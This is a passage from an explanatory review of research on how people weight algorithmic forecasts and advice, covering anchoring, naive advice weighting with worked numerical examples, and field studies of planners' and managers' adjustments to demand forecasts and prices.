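Suppose planners who see a forecast of 210 order 188 on average, and planners who see 190 order 178. Their orders differ by 10 when the forecasts differ by 20, so the weight on the forecast is 0.5. Whether that is too little or too much depends on how accurate the planners and the algorithm are. If planners typically miss by 20 when they work alone, the algorithm misses by 10, and the errors are unrelated, the best weight is 0.8 and they follow the forecast too little. If the planners typically miss by 10 and the algorithm by 20, the best weight is 0.2 and they follow it too much. The researcher should also compare the full spread of estimates with and without advice, because the push-away effect may not show up in the averages.

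A simpler approach is to use a number people know is uninformative. Its best weight is 0, so any movement towards it is anchoring. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt did this in four experiments in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*. Judges moved their estimates towards advice the researchers had described as useless, and the effect remained after the analysis accounted for any deliberate use of it. These judges had already made their own estimates, so estimating first doesn't fully protect people from a bad number.

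### Why people follow anchors too closely and advice too little

People appear too easily influenced by numbers in research on anchoring but too stubborn in research on advice. Both conclusions can be right because the two kinds of experiment use numbers of different quality.

Collins recounts Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, in which a wheel of fortune stopped at either 10 or 65 and people then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. By the formula above, they gave the wheel a weight of (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36. In the studies that Bailey and colleagues pooled, people gave a neutrally described advisor a weight of 0.37.

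The close match is partly luck, since the tasks have little in common, but it illustrates how one habit can produce both results. A weight of 0.36 is far too high for a random number and too low for an estimate from someone as accurate as the judge. Love and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern within one experiment, where people gave accurate advice much less weight than it deserved and poor advice perhaps slightly too much.

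The starting point also differs. People in a standard anchoring experiment see the researcher's number before they have their own, whereas people in a judge-advisor experiment already have an initial estimate when they see the advice. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists anchoring on that estimate as a possible cause of discounting. A planner who adjusts too little will therefore stay too close to the forecast if she sees it first, and too close to her own 150 if she writes that down first. The radiologists who kept 95% of their diagnoses that conflicted with the AI may be an extreme case of anchoring on an initial judgement.

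In *Information Uptake*, Schweickart (2015) places anchors and advice on a single scale of credibility. In three of his experiments, people estimated the populations of various countries, saw figures for some of them and then estimated again. They relied more on figures from more credible sources, mainly because they adopted those figures outright more often. They were also more likely to reject a figure when they could easily see or recall their own earlier estimate. A screen that displays the planner's 150 next to the forecast may therefore make her more likely to keep her own number.

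Schweickart concludes that people mostly control how they use a number, deciding whether to reject it, adopt it or move towards it. The experiments with useless advice suggest that this control is incomplete, because judges moved towards numbers they had no reason to use. If so, telling a planner that a forecast is unreliable will reduce its influence on her order but not eliminate it.

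## Are people's adjustments too uniform across cases?

The planner should give the forecast less weight in the month when the café closes than in an ordinary month. If she always moves her estimate the same share of the way toward the forecast, she makes too little use of what she knows in that month and relies too much on her own guesses in the others.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this naïve advice weighting and argue that people are biased towards it. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask whether people trust algorithms too much or too little, because the same person follows the algorithm too closely when her private information is valuable and not closely enough when it isn't. A training course that persuaded her to trust the forecast more would improve her orders in ordinary months but worsen them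 in the months when her private information is most valuable.

### How the model works

In their model, an algorithm predicts an outcome from public features. A person sees those features and a private one that the algorithm doesn't use. She makes her own prediction, looks at the algorithm's and combines the two. Someone who weights naïvely gives the algorithm's prediction the same weight every time, while someone who weights case by case gives it less weight the more the private feature matters.

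A simplified version of the model shows what goes wrong. Let P be the demand that the public features predict, and let V be the amount that the private feature adds or takes away. Assume that the algorithm handles the public features perfectly, so A = P. The person knows V but makes a mistake, e, in reading the public features:

J = P + V + e

The best final estimate is A + V. If she instead moves a share w of the way from her own number to the algorithm's, she misses the best estimate by

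(1 − w)e − wV

Moving towards the algorithm therefore removes a share w of her mistake, but also the same share of her private information. She should barely move when V is large and go nearly all the way to the algorithm's number when V is close to zero, so a constant weight can't suit both kinds of case.

Balakrishnan and colleagues identify a second flaw, which is that people's final estimates tend to stay between their own number and the algorithm's. In the simplified version, the weight that gives exactly the best estimate is

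w* = e / (V + e)

which lies between 0 and 1 only when V and e have the same sign. Suppose the private feature raises demand, but the person has underestimated the rest. Her number is too low because of her mistake, and the algorithm's is too low because it omits the private feature. No average of two numbers that are both too low can be right, whatever the weight. If her mistakes are unrelated to the private feature and equally likely in either direction, she will face this problem, or its mirror image, in half of all cases.

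### Two products from the experiment

In their 2022 working paper, Balakrishnan and colleagues generated the demand for each product from a simple rule:

demand = 131 + 1.6 × public + 0.75 × private

The algorithm's forecast leaves out the private feature, so it is 131 + 80 = 211 for every product with a public feature of 50. Suppose a participant sees two such products, with private features of 100 and 4. She initially estimates 260 and 240, then gives the algorithm a weight of 0.35 both times.

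| | Private feature = 100 | Private feature = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 211 | 211 |
| Amount the private feature adds | 75 | 3 |
| Best forecast | 286 | 214 |
| Participant's initial estimate | 260 | 240 |
| Final estimate with w = 0.35 | 243 | 230 |
| Error of the final estimate | 43 | 16 |
| Error if she had ignored the algorithm | 26 | 26 |
| Error if she had copied the algorithm | 75 | 3 |

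For the first product, her own estimate was too low and the algorithm's forecast was lower still, so moving towards the forecast increased her error from 26 units to 43. For the second product, the forecast was only 3 units off. Moving part of the way towards it helped, but she was still 16 units off and would have done better to copy it.

If she varies her weight by product but stays between her own number and the algorithm's, she should ignore the algorithm for the first product and give it a weight of 0.9 for the second. This leaves errors of 26 and 0. She can't reach 286 on the first product because that would take a weight of −0.53, which means moving away from the algorithm by about half the distance between the two numbers.

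She could reach both answers without thinking about weights. If she starts from the algorithm's 211 and adds what the private feature is worth, she gets 211 + 75 = 286 and 211 + 3 = 214. This is the divide-and-conquer strategy, and it works here because it doesn't use her reading of the public feature, which caused her mistakes.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* reaches a similar conclusion about companies that feed human judgement into an algorithm. It compares asking people for a forecast with asking how much the algorithm should adjust its own forecast for information it doesn't use. In its theoretical model, asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions because people make random errors. For one of the two products, for example, the participant's estimate is 49 units above the algorithm's, which combines 75 units of private information with an error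 of −26. For the other, it is 29 units above, which combines 3 units of private information with an error of +26. A company that saw only her estimates might mistake the second difference, which is mostly error, for useful information.

### What a constant weight costs

Those initial estimates suit the argument, because the participant's mistake on the first product happens to push her number below the best forecast. A fairer comparison lets her mistakes go either way. Suppose that they average zero, have a typical size of 26 units and are unrelated to the private feature. Her mean squared error, measured from the best forecast, is then

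MSE(w) = (1 − w)² × 26² + w²V²

and the best weight for a given V is 26² / (26² + V²). If half the products have V = 75 and half have V = 3, the typical errors are as follows:

| Strategy | V = 75 | V = 3 | All products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the algorithm | 75 | 3 | 53.1 |
| Ignore the algorithm | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Constant weight of 0.35 | 31.2 | 16.9 | 25.1 |
| Best constant weight (0.19) | 25.5 | 21.0 | 23.3 |
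| Best weight for each type (0.11 and 0.99) | 24.6 | 3.0 | 17.5 |
| Algorithm's forecast plus V | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A participant who always gives the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.35 does hardly better overall than one who ignores it. Using the best constant weight would reduce her error a little. The rest of her error comes from differences between cases, and the split of the error showed that no constant weight can remove it.

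Nearly all the benefit of varying the weight comes from products with little private information, where it cuts the typical error from 21 units to 3. For products with valuable private information, even the best weight only cuts the error from 26 units to 24.6, because averaging is a poor way to use an algorithm that lacks important information. Someone who learned exactly when to trust the algorithm would still waste much of what she knew if she kept averaging its estimate with her own.

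The perfect score in the last row assumes that the participant knows exactly what the private feature is worth. In practice she would have to estimate it, and her forecast would be off by as much as her estimate. If she typically misjudged V by 10 units, her typical error would be 10 for both types of product. That is much better than any weight achieves when V = 75 but worse than copying the algorithm when V = 3.

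### The first experiment

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested for naïve weighting in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. According to the 2022 working paper, 359 people took part in three conditions. The key test was the mixed condition, in which each participant had valuable private information about some products and almost worthless private information about others.

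Participants in that condition should have given the algorithm much less weight when they had valuable information, but the working paper reports no significant difference between the two kinds of product. Balakrishnan and colleagues calculate that the bias towards naïve advice weighting increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

The working paper also has evidence on the second flaw. The best forecast lay between the participant's initial estimate and the algorithm's for fewer than 55% of products, but participants' final estimates lay between the two for more than 82%. So for at least 27% of products, participants chose a number in that range when the best forecast was outside it. The 55% is close to the 50% that the simplified model predicts when people's mistakes are unrelated to their private information.

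Participants left the interval more often than the students in Yaniv's first study, who had no new facts to justify doing so. But they still left it far less often than they should have.

How much accuracy a planner loses by weighting uniformly depends on how much the value of her private information varies, so she can't assume that her own forecasts are 20% to 61% worse. With the typical mistake of 26 units, the best constant weight produces a typical error 33% larger than the best weights for each type when the private feature is worth 75 units in some cases and 3 in others. The increase is only 16% when those values are 40 and 10. If her private information were worth about the same every month, a constant weight would be as accurate as a varying one, but she would still lose accuracy by averaging instead of adding what she knew to the forecast.

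### Did people really use one weight?

Although the difference wasn't significant, participants may have given the algorithm different weights for the two kinds of product, by an amount too small for the experiment to detect. The second experiment suggests that they did. Its control group, who weren't told which features the algorithm used, gave it an average weight of 0.28 when their private information was valuable and 0.37 when it wasn't, according to the working paper.

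That change is in the right direction but small. In the simplified model, the best weights are 0.11 and 0.99. Someone who used 0.28 and 0.37 would have a typical error of 23.0 units, compared with 24.6 with the average of the two every time and 17.5 with the best weights. The evidence therefore suggests that people's adjustments do vary across cases, but too little.

Even the small difference in the control group may not mean that people recognised when their information was valuable. Private information moves a person's initial estimate away from the algorithm's, and Schultze and colleagues found that the weight people give to advice changes with its distance from their own estimate. People tend to keep their own number when the advice is close to it. In the demand task, this would lower the weight on the algorithm for products with worthless private information, where people should copy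 it. Distance could therefore create a difference between the two kinds of product or hide one.

People with similar average weights can also vary their weights in opposite directions, as with the three planners who all averaged 0.6. With 20 products per person, a researcher can estimate how much each participant varied the weight, and those estimates would be better evidence of naïve weighting than the averages.

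The task was also artificial. Online workers had to judge the effect of an abstract private feature with a coefficient of 0.75. The planner knows that the café that closed bought 40 units a month, so she can see at once how much to subtract from the forecast. But she has to notice the closure, realise that it matters and remember it when she places the order. Participants didn't have to do any of this, because they were given their private information, labelled as such.

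The very large gap between the two kinds of product makes the result both more and less convincing. Participants who couldn't respond properly to the difference between 3 units and 75 would probably struggle with smaller differences too. But they may not have realized that this difference separated useless information from valuable information, and at work the best response usually varies less from case to case, so the mistake does less harm.

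There doesn't seem to be a direct replication yet, but *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) provides related evidence from a large experiment on when an algorithm should offer advice. People who received advice in every case often failed to spot the cases where it was most useful. That fits the idea that people use advice too uniformly, but the experiment didn't test whether they average the advice with their own estimate at a fixed weight.

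### Not knowing what the algorithm uses

The most charitable explanation is that people don't know which facts the algorithm has already taken into account. For the product whose best forecast is 286, suppose the participant thinks there is an even chance that the algorithm's forecast of 211 already includes the private feature. From her perspective, demand could be 211 or 286, so her best forecast is 248.5, halfway between them. Given what she knows, she is right to make only half the adjustment.

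Uncertainty about the private feature can't explain everything, though. It should still lead a participant to rely much more on the algorithm for the second product than for the first. The same reasoning gives a forecast of 212.5 for the second product, because the private feature is worth only 3 units there. A participant who ends at 230 must also doubt whether the algorithm uses the public feature properly, or be too confident in her own reading of it.

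People may also fail to notice how much their information overlaps with the algorithm's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has private information, receives an AI's recommendation and may combine the two imperfectly. In the model, how much the AI adds to what the person already knows is one of the main influences on whether it helps. The paper also examines correlation neglect, or treating overlapping sources as if they were independent.

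Correlation neglect could make the two products look more alike than they are. When the private feature is 4, the participant's estimate of 240 is based almost entirely on public information that the algorithm has already used, so it adds very little to the forecast. When the private feature is 100, a large part of her estimate comes from information the algorithm lacks. If she treats her estimate as a separate opinion in both cases, she has no reason to weight it differently.

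The second experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues best supports this explanation. Telling participants which features the algorithm used helped them see how to adjust its prediction and reduced prediction error by 25%, even though the algorithm was otherwise a black box. If participants had already known which features it used, or hadn't cared, the information should have made no difference.

In *Seeing Things Differently*, Kumar, Tham and Steyvers (2025) tested whether people take account of what an advisor can see. They made computer images of jars filled with cylinders, disks or spheres, seen from five angles between the side and the top. Some angles made counting much easier. For example, a person could count the ends of the cylinders from above, but a stack of disks was easier to count from the side.

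Kumar and colleagues first measured how accurate people were from each angle by having 100 people each estimate the number of objects in 30 images. Another 200 people saw pairs of views and chose the one they thought would give the better estimate. They mostly chose the views that had produced smaller errors, so people could tell which angle was better before any advice was involved.

In the main experiment, 275 people estimated the number of objects in a jar from one angle. They then saw an advisor's estimate and the advisor's view of the empty jar, and could revise their own estimate. The advice always came from someone in the first experiment, but 75 participants believed it came from an AI. The average weight participants gave the advice was 0.38 or 0.39, depending on the objects, when they believed the advisor was human, and between 0.46 and 0.49 when they believed it was an AI.

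The weight people gave the advice varied around those averages and was higher when the advisor had the better view. A statistical model that compared the two views generally predicted the weights better than models that included only the participant's view or only the advisor's. The evidence for the comparison model was overwhelming for disks but more modest for cylinders. When the advisor was human, the cylinder data were only about 8 times as likely under the comparison model as under the model that included only the participant's view.

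People don't always weight advice naïvely. Kumar and colleagues found that when people could see what the advisor had to work with, they changed the weight they gave the advice from case to case, without any feedback about the right answers. They still gave the advice less weight than the researchers calculated was best, even when the advisor had the worse view. If they had weighted advice naïvely, they would have given it too much weight in those cases and too little when the advisor had the better view.

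The experiment provides less evidence on whether seeing the advisor's view caused that sensitivity, because no group received the same estimates without the views. The task also differs from demand forecasting because participants don't know of an amount missing from the advice, such as a café's 40 units, that they should add to it. In this task, an advisor with a better angle estimates the same quantity more accurately, so a weighted average makes sense. Kumar and colleagues also limited both the actual and the best weights to between 0 and 1, so their results can't show whether people should have moved outside the two estimates more often.

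Knowing how an algorithm works doesn't always help people judge when to follow it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) found in experiments that people shown a clear model with few features did not follow its predictions more closely when that would have helped them, and were less able to spot its large mistakes.

### A rule that saves effort

People may also use a similar weight every time because it is easy. To vary the weight properly, the participant has to judge, for each of 20 products, what the private feature is worth, whether the algorithm already includes it, and how far to trust her own reading of everything else. Moving about a third of the way toward the algorithm's answer requires none of that thought, and for many products it improves on her initial answer.

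The rule looks even more reasonable if she can't tell the two kinds of product apart. In the example with typical mistakes of 26 units, a constant weight of 0.35 is slightly better than ignoring the algorithm and far better than always copying it. A participant who tried only those three strategies could easily settle on the constant weight and never learn that another approach would do better.

In the third experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, encouraging participants to adjust the algorithm's prediction only for their private information, instead of averaging it with their own prediction, reduced prediction error by 34%. This suggests that the method people use is part of the problem, but it doesn't prove that they had been averaging to save effort. They may not have thought of the alternative.

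The first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues fits the effort explanation somewhat better, because extra time seemed to help people tell which of an AI's predictions were wrong. Their second experiment gave this explanation much less support, and neither experiment measured weight of advice.

If effort is the cause, people should vary their weights more when they are rewarded more for accuracy or have fewer cases. They should also make an exception when private information is too important to ignore. The planner might routinely move a third of the way to each of thirty forecasts but stop to think about the one that includes a large customer who has just gone bankrupt.

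### Too little response to the strength of evidence

Uniform weighting may be one example of a broader habit, which Massey and Wu call "system neglect". People react mainly to a signal and pay too little attention to the system that produced it, including how noisy that system is. As a result, they overreact to unreliable signals and underreact to reliable ones. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler describe a similar pattern, in which people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence.

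Naïve advice weighting also makes adjustments too uniform. The participant's own estimate contains strong evidence when the private feature is worth 75 units and weak evidence when it is worth 3. She departs from the algorithm too little in the first case and too much in the second. Even a participant who knew exactly which features the algorithm used would make this error if she responded too little to the difference between strong and weak evidence.

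People might respond so little because they are unsure how to work out the best answer. Enke and Graeber argue that this uncertainty makes people lean towards an intermediate default, so their responses to different problems are too similar. If the algorithm deserves a weight of 0.1 in one case and 0.9 in another, a participant who isn't sure of either weight may choose something in between both times. On this account, she notices that the cases differ but doesn't trust herself enough to adjust fully for the difference.

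Other experiments on advice also find that people respond too little to its quality. In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) found that advice influenced people's guesses in a paid task regardless of how good they thought it was. This is a more serious problem than not knowing how good the advice is, because giving people accurate beliefs about an advisor won't help if they don't act on them.

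But people do respond somewhat to the accuracy of advice, as Cillo and colleagues showed by telling them how accurate each source was. When the advice became poor in the colour-estimation experiment by Love and colleagues, participants changed the weight they gave it by a little over a third as much as they should have. They had a better chance to learn than most participants in such experiments, because they saw the correct answer after each trial and the quality of the advice stayed the same for long stretches. Whether the planner has private information changes from one product to the next, which may make it harder for her to respond.

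### Which explanations can the evidence separate?

Feature transparency helps, which shows that part of the problem is that people don't know enough about the algorithm. Ignorance isn't the whole explanation if people who have the relevant information still respond too little to it. The jar experiment suggests that they do, since people who could see the advisor's view still fell short of the best weights. However, people could also fall short because they discount advice in general, even if they are sensitive to differences between cases.

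An effort-saving rule is much harder to distinguish from insensitivity to the strength of evidence, because both predict nearly uniform weights. The control group's weights of 0.28 and 0.37 seem to count against a strictly constant rule, but the difference might come from distance, or from a minority of people who varied their weights a lot while everyone else used the same one. The improvement in the third experiment also fits both explanations. A person who adds the private feature's value to the forecast no longer needs to choose a weight, so she could do better whether she had previously been avoiding effort or misjudging the strength of her evidence.

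A better test would tell participants exactly which features the algorithm uses, which removes the first explanation. The researcher could give each person many products whose private information ranges gradually from worthless to very valuable, while keeping the initial estimates and the algorithm's forecasts the same distance apart. Someone with a fixed rule should keep the same weight on the algorithm's forecast until the private information becomes too important to ignore, then change it sharply, while someone who responds too little to the strength of evidence should change it a little at every step.

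The researcher could also pay some participants more for accuracy. Higher pay should make people drop a rule they use only to save effort, but it should help less if they are trying hard and still misjudge the evidence. The researcher would have to analyze each person's weights separately, because if people switch sharply at different points, their average weight can change as gradually as the weights of one insensitive person.

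## Do forecasters' and managers' adjustments improve on the algorithm?

Company records seldom include a person's initial estimate, so researchers usually can't calculate a weight of advice from them. A typical file on the planner's product contains the algorithm's forecast of 200, her final forecast of 165 and the month's sales of 170. Researchers can tell from these figures whether her change made the forecast more accurate.

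### Forecast value added

The usual measure is forecast value added, which is the algorithm's error minus the error of the final forecast. The algorithm was off by 30 units and the planner by 5, so her forecast value added was +25. Suppose the next month the algorithm forecasts 200 again, she changes it to 185 and the shop sells 205. The errors are 5 and 20, so her forecast value added is −15. Her average over the two months is +5, even though her second adjustment made the forecast worse.

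Companies use the measure to evaluate each change a person or department makes to the forecast (Doherty, 2024). If the sales team had raised the first month's forecast to 220 before the planner cut it to 165, the sales team's value added would have been −20 and the planner's 45.

The way accuracy is measured can make lowered forecasts look better than they are. Suppose customers want 190 units, but a planner cuts the forecast from 200 to 160 and the shop stocks 160. It sells all 160, so her forecast looks perfect. Percentage errors also favour low forecasts. A miss of 100 units is a 100% error if the forecast was 200 and the shop sold 100, but a 50% error if the forecast was 100 and the shop sold 200.

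Forecast value added also doesn't show why an adjustment helped. The planner may have known about the café, or the algorithm may have been so poor that almost any sensible person could have improved on it.

### Four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined over 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Adjustments improved accuracy on average at the three manufacturers, which made drugs, food and household cleaning products, but not at the retailer. The detailed figures here come from the working-paper version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), which covers 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 products. They may differ slightly from the published figures.

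In each company, software forecast the next period's demand from past sales. Staff from departments such as marketing, production and sales then met to review the forecasts and agree on final figures. The manufacturers changed about 70% of their monthly forecasts, while the retailer changed only about 10% of its weekly ones. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that the retailer's four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to get through each week, which may explain the lower rate.

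The table shows the percentage error of the forecasts that people changed. The averages leave out the most extreme 2% of errors.

| Forecasts | Median error of algorithm | Median error after change | Average error of algorithm | Average error after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 20.2% | 17.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 20.7% | 15.7% | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 21.2% | 43.2% | 32.1% | 64.9% |
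| Retailer, lowered | 25.0% | 20.9% | 40.9% | 28.5% |

The manufacturers improved accuracy by every measure when they lowered a forecast. When they raised one, the median error fell but the average error rose, because a few of the increases led to very large errors.

Across all the forecasts the manufacturers changed, the average error fell by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin write that a ban on upward changes would have increased this improvement to more than 20 points. But on the working paper's figures, 20 points is the gain on the lowered forecasts alone. Averaged over all the changed forecasts, the ban would have raised the gain from 3.6 to about 9 points.

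The retailer's results look terrible partly because its staff weren't always trying to predict sales. Fildes and Goodwin found that they often chose a level of demand that sales were unlikely to exceed, so that the shops wouldn't run out. If the algorithm forecast 500 units, they might enter 550 as their forecast. That may have been a sensible amount to stock, but it counts as an error if the shops sell 500. The staff had never worked out how much extra stock was worth holding, so the records don't show that these were good stocking decisions.

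The manufacturers' staff tended to change the forecasts that needed changing. The forecasts they left alone had almost no bias, with a median error of about 1%. The ones they raised had typically been 9.8% too low, and the ones they lowered had been 14.0% too high. After the changes, the lowered forecasts were typically only 2.2% too low, but the raised ones were 9.4% too high. Staff mostly recognised when a forecast was too low, but they raised it about twice as much as they should have.

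That doesn't prove they had private information. At the food manufacturer and the retailer, using the last period's sales as the forecast did well compared with the algorithm, which suggests the software was weak. Across the companies, adjustments in the same direction as the latest movement in sales helped most. They cut the median error by 6.1 percentage points after a rise and 12.1 after a fall, whereas adjustments in the opposite direction made little difference. Fildes and colleagues suspect that the special events behind these adjustments had already begun to affect sales. But people may also have been correcting an algorithm that was slow to follow recent sales, and a better algorithm could have followed them without human help.

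### Too often, too far or in the wrong direction

The planner can lose accuracy by changing a forecast she should leave alone, by changing it by the wrong amount, or by moving it in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues sorted the changes by where actual sales ended up:

| Forecasts | Right direction, not far enough | Right direction, too far | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 34% | 32% | 34% |
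| Manufacturers, lowered | 47% | 25% | 28% |
| Retailer, raised | 17% | 32% | 51% |
| Retailer, lowered | 46% | 33% | 21% |

Chance would put even perfect changes into all three columns of the table, so an entry there is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose the planner correctly takes 40 units off the forecast of 200 because the café is closing, but a heatwave then brings in extra customers and the shop sells 210. In the records, her change will appear to be in the wrong direction. If random swings in sales follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40 units, a correct cut of 40 will look wrong in 16% of months, and a correct cut of 10 will look wrong in 40%.

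If the final forecasts were as likely to be too high as too low, about half the changes would fall in the "not far enough" column. For the manufacturers' lowered forecasts the figure is 47%, roughly what good cuts would produce, although Fildes and colleagues interpret these cuts as too small, a sign of optimism. The figures for raised forecasts are well below half, at 34% for the manufacturers and 17% for the retailer. People who raised forecasts therefore went too far, or raised forecasts they should have left alone.

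Changes in the wrong direction harmed accuracy most. When the manufacturers wrongly raised a forecast, they increased its error by 44 percentage points on average. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that avoiding half of these mistakes would improve accuracy by 7 points, though some must have been unavoidable bad luck. Fildes and colleagues also tested whether people had expected an event too early, in which case they should rarely have been wrong again the following month. In the month after a mistake, 33% of the manufacturers' changes were also in the wrong direction, about the same as usual.

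Whether people adjust too often is the hardest of these to judge, because the records don't show what they knew. Small adjustments seem the most likely to be unnecessary. Fildes and colleagues split adjustments at the median size and found that the manufacturers' smaller increases were in the right direction 55% of the time, compared with 74% for larger increases. For cuts, the figures were 63% and 79%. They attribute the gap to the quality of people's information, since someone with reliable information will risk a bigger change.

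That is probably part of it, but small changes would do worse on this test even if all of them were justified. In the example with random swings of 40 units, a correct cut of 10 looks right only 60% of the time, not far from the manufacturers' figures. Random swings can't explain why the retailer's smaller increases were right only 36% of the time.

Fildes and colleagues tested whether preventing the smaller half of all changes would improve accuracy. It generally did not, partly because many small cuts to forecasts had helped. The better argument against small changes is that they take time. The drug company held 17 forecast review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

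### Larger samples and better algorithms

Later studies are less favorable to human adjustments. Franses and Legerstee (2010), in *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?*, studied experts in 35 countries who adjusted sales forecasts for pharmaceutical products. The experts' forecasts were at best as good as the model's and more often worse. Franses and Legerstee found that this was because the experts gave too much weight to their own contribution.

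Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. Tiny random changes would also have improved about half, so this is a weak result for a process that takes so much work. Adjustments that help only half the products can still produce a large overall gain if the improvements are larger than the losses. As in the four companies, upward changes were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward changes typically helped, especially large ones.

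The same study comes closest to testing whether people adjust more when they have something to add. It found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant cues, or to cues that were less useful for predicting demand. *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (2024), a talk by Fildes and Goodwin about the same data, gives a large error in the previous forecast as one example of what can prompt a change. If snow kept customers away last month and the algorithm's forecast was much too high, a planner might cut this month's forecast because of that error, even though the snow is over.

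The algorithms in the four companies were simple. In *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) studied a better one, whose AI-generated demand forecasts planners could change. The data covered 30 million daily forecasts for individual products and stores at a major European retailer, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, from Kühne Logistics University, where two of the researchers worked. On average, the planners' changes did not improve accuracy, but they did for expensive products and for products that weren't fresh food.

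Planners may take more care over expensive products, and steadier demand for goods that keep may make a wrong forecast easier to spot, but both explanations are guesses. The gains also don't show that planners concentrated on these products. If they had adjusted only these forecasts, their changes should have helped on average.

Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found a similar limit in a field experiment in retail. People improved machine-learning forecasts most when the forecasts were long-term and uncertainty was low, and were least likely to help with short-term forecasts under high uncertainty. This counts against the view that companies need human judgement most when demand is unpredictable. People may notice more in those conditions, but much of what they notice is likely to be noise.

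Adjustments may still bring large gains when they respond to particular pieces of news. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, a summary from the University of Arkansas's Walton College, says that people can improve forecasts when they know about a special event unknown to the system, such as a strike at a supplier or a competitor running short of stock. A planner who hears such news twice a year could be very useful in those two months and still have a negative forecast value added for the year if she also changes the forecast in the other ten.

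### When the number is a price or an order

A company can easily calculate how wrong a forecast would have been if nobody had changed it, because a forecast usually doesn't affect how much customers want to buy. Changes to prices and stock levels are harder to evaluate because they can affect sales. If a manager overrides a recommended price of €20 and charges €15, the company learns what it sold at €15 but not what it would have sold at €20, so the records alone can't show whether she was right.

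An experiment can get around this by letting people override the algorithm in some cases but not in others. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, did this at a car parts retailer that used a data-driven tool. Letting merchants override the tool lowered profit on average, but raised it for products in their growth stage, when sales are still climbing.

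Merchants may have improved on the tool for growth-stage products because they had private information about them. A tool that learns from past sales has little data on a part that has only recently started selling, whereas a merchant may know which cars are becoming popular. She probably has less to add for an older part with years of sales data. But the merchants also overrode the tool where they lacked useful knowledge, and those losses outweighed the gains. On these results, the retailer would have made more money by allowing overrides only for growth-stage products than by allowing all overrides or none.

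*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examined why managers at the fashion retailer Zara overrode recommended prices in clearance sales. Zara's algorithm forecast demand and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue. In a 2008 trial in two countries, the algorithm had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%, but managers still made the final pricing decisions. In the winter 2010 sales, they accepted 61.0% of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in countries where franchises ran them.

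When managers disagreed with the algorithm, they usually set a lower price. In franchise countries, their price was lower than the algorithm's in 38.5% of cases and higher in 15.1%. Often they cut a price that the algorithm had recommended leaving unchanged.

Before Zara had the algorithm, managers usually cut a price when the stock looked likely to outlast the sale. They also cut prices to merge two price groups, which left them with fewer prices to set. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that managers still followed these rules after the algorithm was introduced. For each extra week that the stock was due to last, managers were about one percentage point more likely to override the recommendation, and the prices they set were further from it. But leaving some clothes unsold can bring in more money than selling everything at a very low price.

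Zara's managers treated cases differently, but for a poor reason. They responded to how long the stock would last, which the company's system already calculated and displayed on the screen, so they were not adding private information. They resemble the third planner in the earlier example, who greatly varied the weight she gave the forecast but trusted it in the wrong month. Telling managers to vary their adjustments more would not help those who already respond strongly to the wrong thing.

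Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out that a manager who accepted a recommendation may have already planned to set the same price, so even the 61.0% doesn't measure how much the algorithm influenced people.

Zara later showed managers the revenue measure that the algorithm was designed to maximise, but this had no clear effect. It then added each manager's own result from the previous year for comparison, and the share of recommendations that franchise managers accepted rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the share accepted by managers of Zara's own shops. The revenue measure also rose between 2010 and 2013, but other things changed over that period, so the rise is weaker evidence than the trial.

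Workload also affects how often people override an algorithm, regardless of what they know about the product. When managers of Zara's own shops had more price groups to deal with, they overrode the algorithm more, whereas franchise managers overrode it slightly less. *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, a summary from the University of Salzburg, describes a study of hotel pricing by Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, who found that managers received so many recommendations that they struggled to change room prices. A hotel manager who leaves yesterday's price in place may have overlooked the algorithm's advice rather than rejected it.

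Some overrides point to a fault in the algorithm. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite several studies, including one by Sun and colleagues (2019) on warehouse work, in which people improved the algorithm once they understood why its users departed from it. For example, a packer who keeps choosing a larger box than the software recommends may know that the items don't fit in the smaller one. If so, the company should add that information to the software so that she doesn't have to correct it each time.

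### Other habits that could explain the records

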